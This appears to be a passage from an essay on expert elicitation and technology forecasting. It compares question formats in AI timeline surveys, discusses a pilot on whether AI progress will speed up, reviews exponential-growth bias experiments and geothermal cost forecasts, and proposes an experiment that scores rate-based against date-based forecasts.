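Nobody has established why forecasts come out later when people are given years and asked for probabilities. People asked for a year may give a customary answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes the old tendency to place general AI 15 to 25 years away, and leaves open whether the recent shift to earlier dates reflects real learning or the same tendency. An answer of 17 years fits that tendency. People asked for the probability for a stated year can't give a customary number of years, but their forecasts may be later simply because they are cautious and choose low probabilities.

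Researchers could learn more by scoring the two versions separately on the survey's 39 narrower tasks, some of which AI systems have since done. Each task has around 250 estimates, and although the published dates pool both versions, the anonymised answers are public. But if one version moves every date in the same direction, its score will depend on which milestones are included. In 2023 researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem within 27 years, and it took about three. The wording that gave earlier dates would score better on that milestone, but probably worse on cheap hydrogen, which has come more slowly than forecasters expected.

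The difference may also be smaller outside technology forecasting. Health researchers often need doctors' estimates of quantities that nobody has measured, and they use the same two formats. The expert gives either probabilities for stated ranges of values or values for stated probabilities. The experiments behind *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* suggest that both formats represent an expert's uncertainty equally well, with some preference for stated ranges. The guidance lets organisations choose either format if they use it consistently. However, doctors estimating how many patients relapse can draw on patients they have seen, while experts forecasting when machines will do every task have no comparable experience.

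A third approach is to ask people what others believe, which might draw out opinions they hesitate to give as their own. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey in which AI researchers gave a median 25% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034. When asked what the median among AI researchers would be, they typically guessed 50%. Asking only the second question would have made the field seem twice as confident as it was.

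### Every task or every occupation

Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the 2023 answers even more than changing the date format did. A separate random group forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates would be close together if the wording made no difference.

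The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys. The date for occupations also moved around much more, from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, while the date for tasks moved from 2061 to 2060 and then 2047. Grace and her colleagues don't know the cause, but they list several candidates:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
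- The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after people had named a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed the date back.
- People may have included physical work under "occupations" but not under "tasks".
- Some may have forecast when employers would actually replace workers, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

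We therefore can't infer from either 2047 or 2116 how fast respondents think AI is improving, because each date also depends on the distance to the goal and any expected change in speed. If both groups had the same goal in mind and expected constant progress, the group asked about occupations would have to think AI was advancing about a quarter as fast as the other group thought. Random assignment makes that very unlikely. The groups more probably imagined different goals and agreed about speed, but the survey can't show this because it collected only dates on these two questions.

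To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three answers and averaged the curves. If someone gives only a 30% chance within 50 years, the shape of the curve determines when their chance reaches 50%. The curve also assumes that the event will happen eventually. A date like 2116 therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, and answers from people who privately think "perhaps never" make it later.

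### Asking whether progress will speed up

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot that asked directly about the speed of AI progress. The 18 participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The main question was how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029.

To make "three times as fast" measurable, the organisers used *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used to build a model with improvements in algorithms. They asked how many times more computing power an older model's developers would have needed to match a newer, better model, using only the algorithms of their day and with about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much as the older ones to reach the same performance, effective compute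 grew fourfold.

The speed-up would count if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Suppose it doubled every six months in those six years. That is twelve doublings, or growth by a factor of 4,096. Twelve doublings in two years would mean doubling every two months, which would raise the yearly growth factor from 4 to 64. Someone who took "three times as fast" to mean tripling the yearly factor, from 4 to 12, would be thinking of growth by a factor of only 144 in two years.

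Under this definition, a forecaster can also give a low probability while expecting fast progress. If effective compute kept doubling every six months until 2029, the answer to the question would be no, and a forecaster who had assumed exponential growth would be right. METR points out that even keeping up the old pace required investment that might be unsustainable.

| Condition | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
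|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The stated condition removed most of the disagreement, but only because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 18% as the figure for "forecasters", which hides the difference between the two groups. Neither group would have learned much from very high scores on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, since many already expected AI systems to reach them by 2027. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought the speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

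Conditional questions like these also allow a check on whether someone's answers fit together. Call the speed-up S and the research result R. Then

P(S) = P(S if R) × P(R) + P(S if not R) × P(not R)

A person who gives 8% overall and 18% if R happens can't think R is more than about 44% likely, because 44% of 18% is already about 8%. A person who gives 20% and 20.5% must think either that R is almost certain or that it makes almost no difference. This check works only on each person's own answers. The pilot's figures are medians, and the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

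Some participants seem to have understood the question differently from how its designers meant it. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were divided about that. So some participants were forecasting a milestone instead of a growth rate, and what counted as reaching it was unclear, as it was in the surveys that asked for dates. The organisers warn that a few people's answers could change some of the pilot's averages a great deal. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science.

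The question stays open until 2029, when it will be possible to check the answer. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate. That is below the threshold, an average of three times the old pace over two years, but it suggests that 8% was low. The 2023 survey included a question that will be harder to check. Grace and colleagues asked how likely a "dramatic" increase in the rate of technological progress would be within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and the median answer was 20%. The question gave a factor of ten as an example but didn't say how to measure technological progress, so two people could look at the same future and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

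### Getting experts to admit more uncertainty

Experts' ranges for energy costs have usually been too narrow, but interviewing experts in person makes the ranges wider. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts forecast the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, carbon capture and two kinds of bioenergy. Experts who answered in person gave wider ranges than those who answered online or by post, and their best cases were more optimistic. Experts in private companies were generally more confident than academics and public officials.

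Solar power costs later fell below what most specialists had expected, so both effects of interviewing look like improvements for solar forecasts. But the teams that ran the 16 studies chose whom to ask and how, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of expert who agrees to an interview. No one can score the answers until 2030.

Savage and colleagues proposed the second change in 2021. Their procedure uses two groups of experts, one that knows the technology and the other that knows about public policy and how people adopt new products. The organisers combine the two groups' judgements over several rounds. In a pilot, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Such a briefing might have helped the solar specialists of 2007, who had no special knowledge of silicon supplies or Chinese factories.

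A wider range isn't automatically a better one, since a range from zero to infinity always contains the answer. Statisticians therefore use a score that penalises both width and misses. For a range that someone is 80% sure of, the penalty is

width + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside the range

Suppose one expert says that a country will have 200 to 300 gigawatts in 2030, and a more cautious one says 150 to 500. If the outcome is 280, their penalties are 100 and 350, so the first expert does better. If the outcome is 450, the penalties are 1,600 and 350, and the cautious expert does better. Over many forecasts, people get the lowest average penalty by giving the range they actually believe. The Savage pilot showed that briefings widen ranges, but nobody has yet shown that briefings lower this penalty.

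### Formats tested against a right answer

Arithmetic problems have right answers, so experiments on exponential growth bias can show whether a format improves accuracy. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) describe the full version of their outbreak experiment with 459 Swiss students. They randomly gave students either the daily growth rate or the equivalent doubling time, and randomly asked them either how many cases there would be after 30 days or how long it would take to reach a million. Giving doubling times alone reduced the bias, but asking for a time instead of a number of cases mattered at least as much.

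The table gives the median answers. The percentages in brackets are the daily growth rates at which each answer would have been correct.

| What students learned and had to estimate | Growth of 26% a day | Growth of 9% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate; cases after 30 days | 15,000 (9.5%) | 5,000 (5.6%) |
| Doubling time; cases after 30 days | 256,000 (20%) | 15,000 (9.5%) |
| Growth rate; days until a million cases | 30 (26%) | 90 (8.0%) |
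| Doubling time; days until a million cases | 30 (26%) | 80 (9.1%) |
| Correct answer | about 1 million, or 30 days | about 13,000, or 80 days |

Of the students who learned the fast growth rate and estimated cases, 90% underestimated the growth, compared with 21% of those who learned the doubling time and estimated days. Changing the question removed most of the error without any teaching, although the second group still made mistakes, since a correct median leaves many people's estimates too high or too low.

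This result favours asking for a date, which seems to contradict Hanson's advice. But the students knew the growth rate and had every reason to assume it would continue, whereas specialists forecasting their own field must estimate the rate and judge whether it will last. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel faced this harder task in the spring of 2026, and the experts' date for an eight-hour time horizon was much more pessimistic than their forecast for the end of the year. Asking for a date probably removes arithmetic errors but adds doubts about the distant future.

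In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele also tested how well students judge the effect of a change in growth rate. The students estimated how many cases the country would avoid within 30 days if social distancing and similar measures cut growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer is about 985,000. The median estimate was 8,600 among students who were given the growth rates and 82,000 among those given the doubling times. When the second group answered separate questions about growth at the two rates, their median answers were 256,000 and 15,000 cases, a difference of 241,000, so they underestimated the effect of the change even more than they underestimated the growth itself. More than four in five students believed that most other participants would underestimate the growth, but this awareness didn't keep them from underestimating it too.

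For technology forecasting, this suggests asking experts for the current rate of progress and how they expect it to change, then calculating the forecast by computer, because people are especially bad at combining the two in their heads.

Logarithmic graphs help people extend a trend, but they are a less certain improvement because people can misread the axis. In 2020 Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans graphs of COVID-19 deaths and asked which week had more deaths. About 84% of those who saw an ordinary scale answered correctly, compared with about 41% of those who saw a logarithmic one. Engineers read logarithmic charts regularly, so they would probably gain more from them than the public would.

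#### Asking about the technology's traits

The method of Sievert and colleagues goes furthest in avoiding questions about the future, because it derives a learning rate from experts' ratings of a technology's traits. Its test on three established technologies gives some evidence that the method is accurate, as well as that it changes the answers. This evidence is weaker than a real forecast would provide, because anyone who rates solar panels today knows that they became cheap and may call them simple partly for that reason.

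Geothermal power will be a harder test of the method, because two ways of consulting experts have led to nearly opposite expectations. The IEA's 2024 report used expert elicitation to project that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* starts from the record of all 514 plants built over seventy years, 206 of which have cost data. Costs have risen by about 20% with each doubling of capacity, though the estimate is rough. The researchers then interviewed 51 experts about the reasons and had experts rate two newer designs, one that fractures hot rock to let water through and one that circulates fluid in a closed underground loop.

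Interviewees explained why experience has helped so little. Every underground reservoir differs, drilling crews carry much of their knowledge in their heads, and permits vary from place to place. "One can learn very little from other geothermal projects", one interviewee said, unless they are next door. The researchers concluded that the newer designs may improve faster with experience within a country, as American plants have, but are unlikely to get rapidly cheaper worldwide as solar panels did.

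At a learning rate of 20%, an 80% fall in cost would need just over seven doublings of capacity, to about 150 times the starting level. Growth on that scale is easier for a new design with few plants than for geothermal power as a whole, which grew by only 0.2 gigawatts in 2024. By 2035 it should be clear which answer was closer.

### The comparison nobody has published

No published study seems to have asked specialists for both the current rate of progress and a calendar date on the same question, then scored both answers against what happened. The closest attempts each lack part of this. Hanson's respondents gave only past progress. The surveys by Grace and her colleagues collected both kinds of answer, but about human-level AI, which hasn't arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast a level and a date for the same measure, but the level question was about the end of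 2026, not the current rate.

Formal elicitation is routine in medicine, yet Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) found little research there on whether any method is more useful than another. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, they invited 27 clinical experts to estimate the same quantities in two ways. This design shows whether the answers differ, but judging which method is better requires the true values.

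### A possible experiment

An experiment on technology would need publicly recorded measures that are likely to change noticeably within a few years, such as AI time horizons, the price of battery packs, the cost of hydrogen and the capacity of hard disks. The organisers should choose them by a fixed rule before anyone forecasts, and include both slowly and rapidly improving technologies. If they used only AI benchmarks, whichever question produced the earliest dates would probably score best.

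For each measure they would set a goal, such as 1,000 gigawatts, and show every participant the same past figures. That matters because many energy modellers went wrong by starting from an old cost. The organisers would then assign specialists at random to one of three groups:

- The date group says in which years the chance of reaching the goal will be 10%, 50% and 90%.
- The rate group gives the current doubling time and says how much faster or slower each coming year will be than the one before, with a range for each answer. The organisers calculate the dates.
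- The third group answers the rate questions, names a date, and only then sees the date that its own rates imply. It may revise either answer.

The calculation for the second group is short. Let H be the current doubling time in years, D the number of doublings still needed, and c the factor by which the pace changes each year, so that c = 1.05 means 5% more doublings each year than the year before. The wait is

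ln(1 + D × H × ln c) / ln c

If c is 1, the wait is D × H. If c is below 1 and the bracket is zero or negative, the technology never reaches the goal. The next table applies this to the country with 100 gigawatts growing by 25% a year, for which H is 3.1 years and D is 3.3.

| Yearly change in pace | Years until 1,000 gigawatts |
|---|---|
| 10% faster | 7.2 |
| 5% faster | 8.4 |
| None | 10.3 |
| 5% slower | 14.7 |
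| 10% slower | never (levels off near 830) |

A slowdown of 5% a year delays the goal by more than four years, but a speed-up of the same size brings it forward by only two. Specialists who agree on the current rate of progress can therefore give very different dates if they expect that rate to change differently. The organisers should take the median of the implied dates, because a mean can't include forecasts in which the goal is never reached.

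The baseline would be the constant-percentage trend rule that Farmer and Lafond tested, which needs only past figures and includes a formula for the range of likely error. If the specialists can't beat it, there is little reason to ask them about quantities with good historical data.

Scoring should cover every goal, including those the technology hasn't reached by the closing date. A comparison limited to events that happened, like Mullins's, leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts. Each person's answers imply a probability that the technology will reach a goal by that date, and a Brier score can grade that probability whether or not the technology reaches the goal.

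Recruiting enough specialists is a practical difficulty. Schonger and Sele calculated that they needed 97 people in each group to detect a difference of 20 percentage points in the share of biased answers, so three groups would need about 300 specialists. Each specialist could forecast several technologies, but those answers wouldn't be independent, since someone who is optimistic about batteries is likely to be optimistic about hydrogen too.

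The design would separate errors that a single date mixes together. The organisers could check the stated doubling times against the data immediately, and the expected changes in pace after a year or two. In the third group, the gap between the date a person names and the date implied by that person's rates would measure the error in converting rates to dates. If specialists know the rate but name dates that are much too late for it, that would support Kurzweil's account. If their rates and arithmetic are sound but they expect a slowdown that doesn't come, they have misjudged the future pace, and asking about the present rate can't fix that.

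A smaller version would cost very little because the Forecasting Research Institute already surveys a panel of more than 300 experts who forecast time horizons. In a later round, the institute could ask a random half of the panel for the current doubling time, and how they expect it to change, before asking for a date. If the horizon keeps doubling every few months, the first results would arrive within a year.
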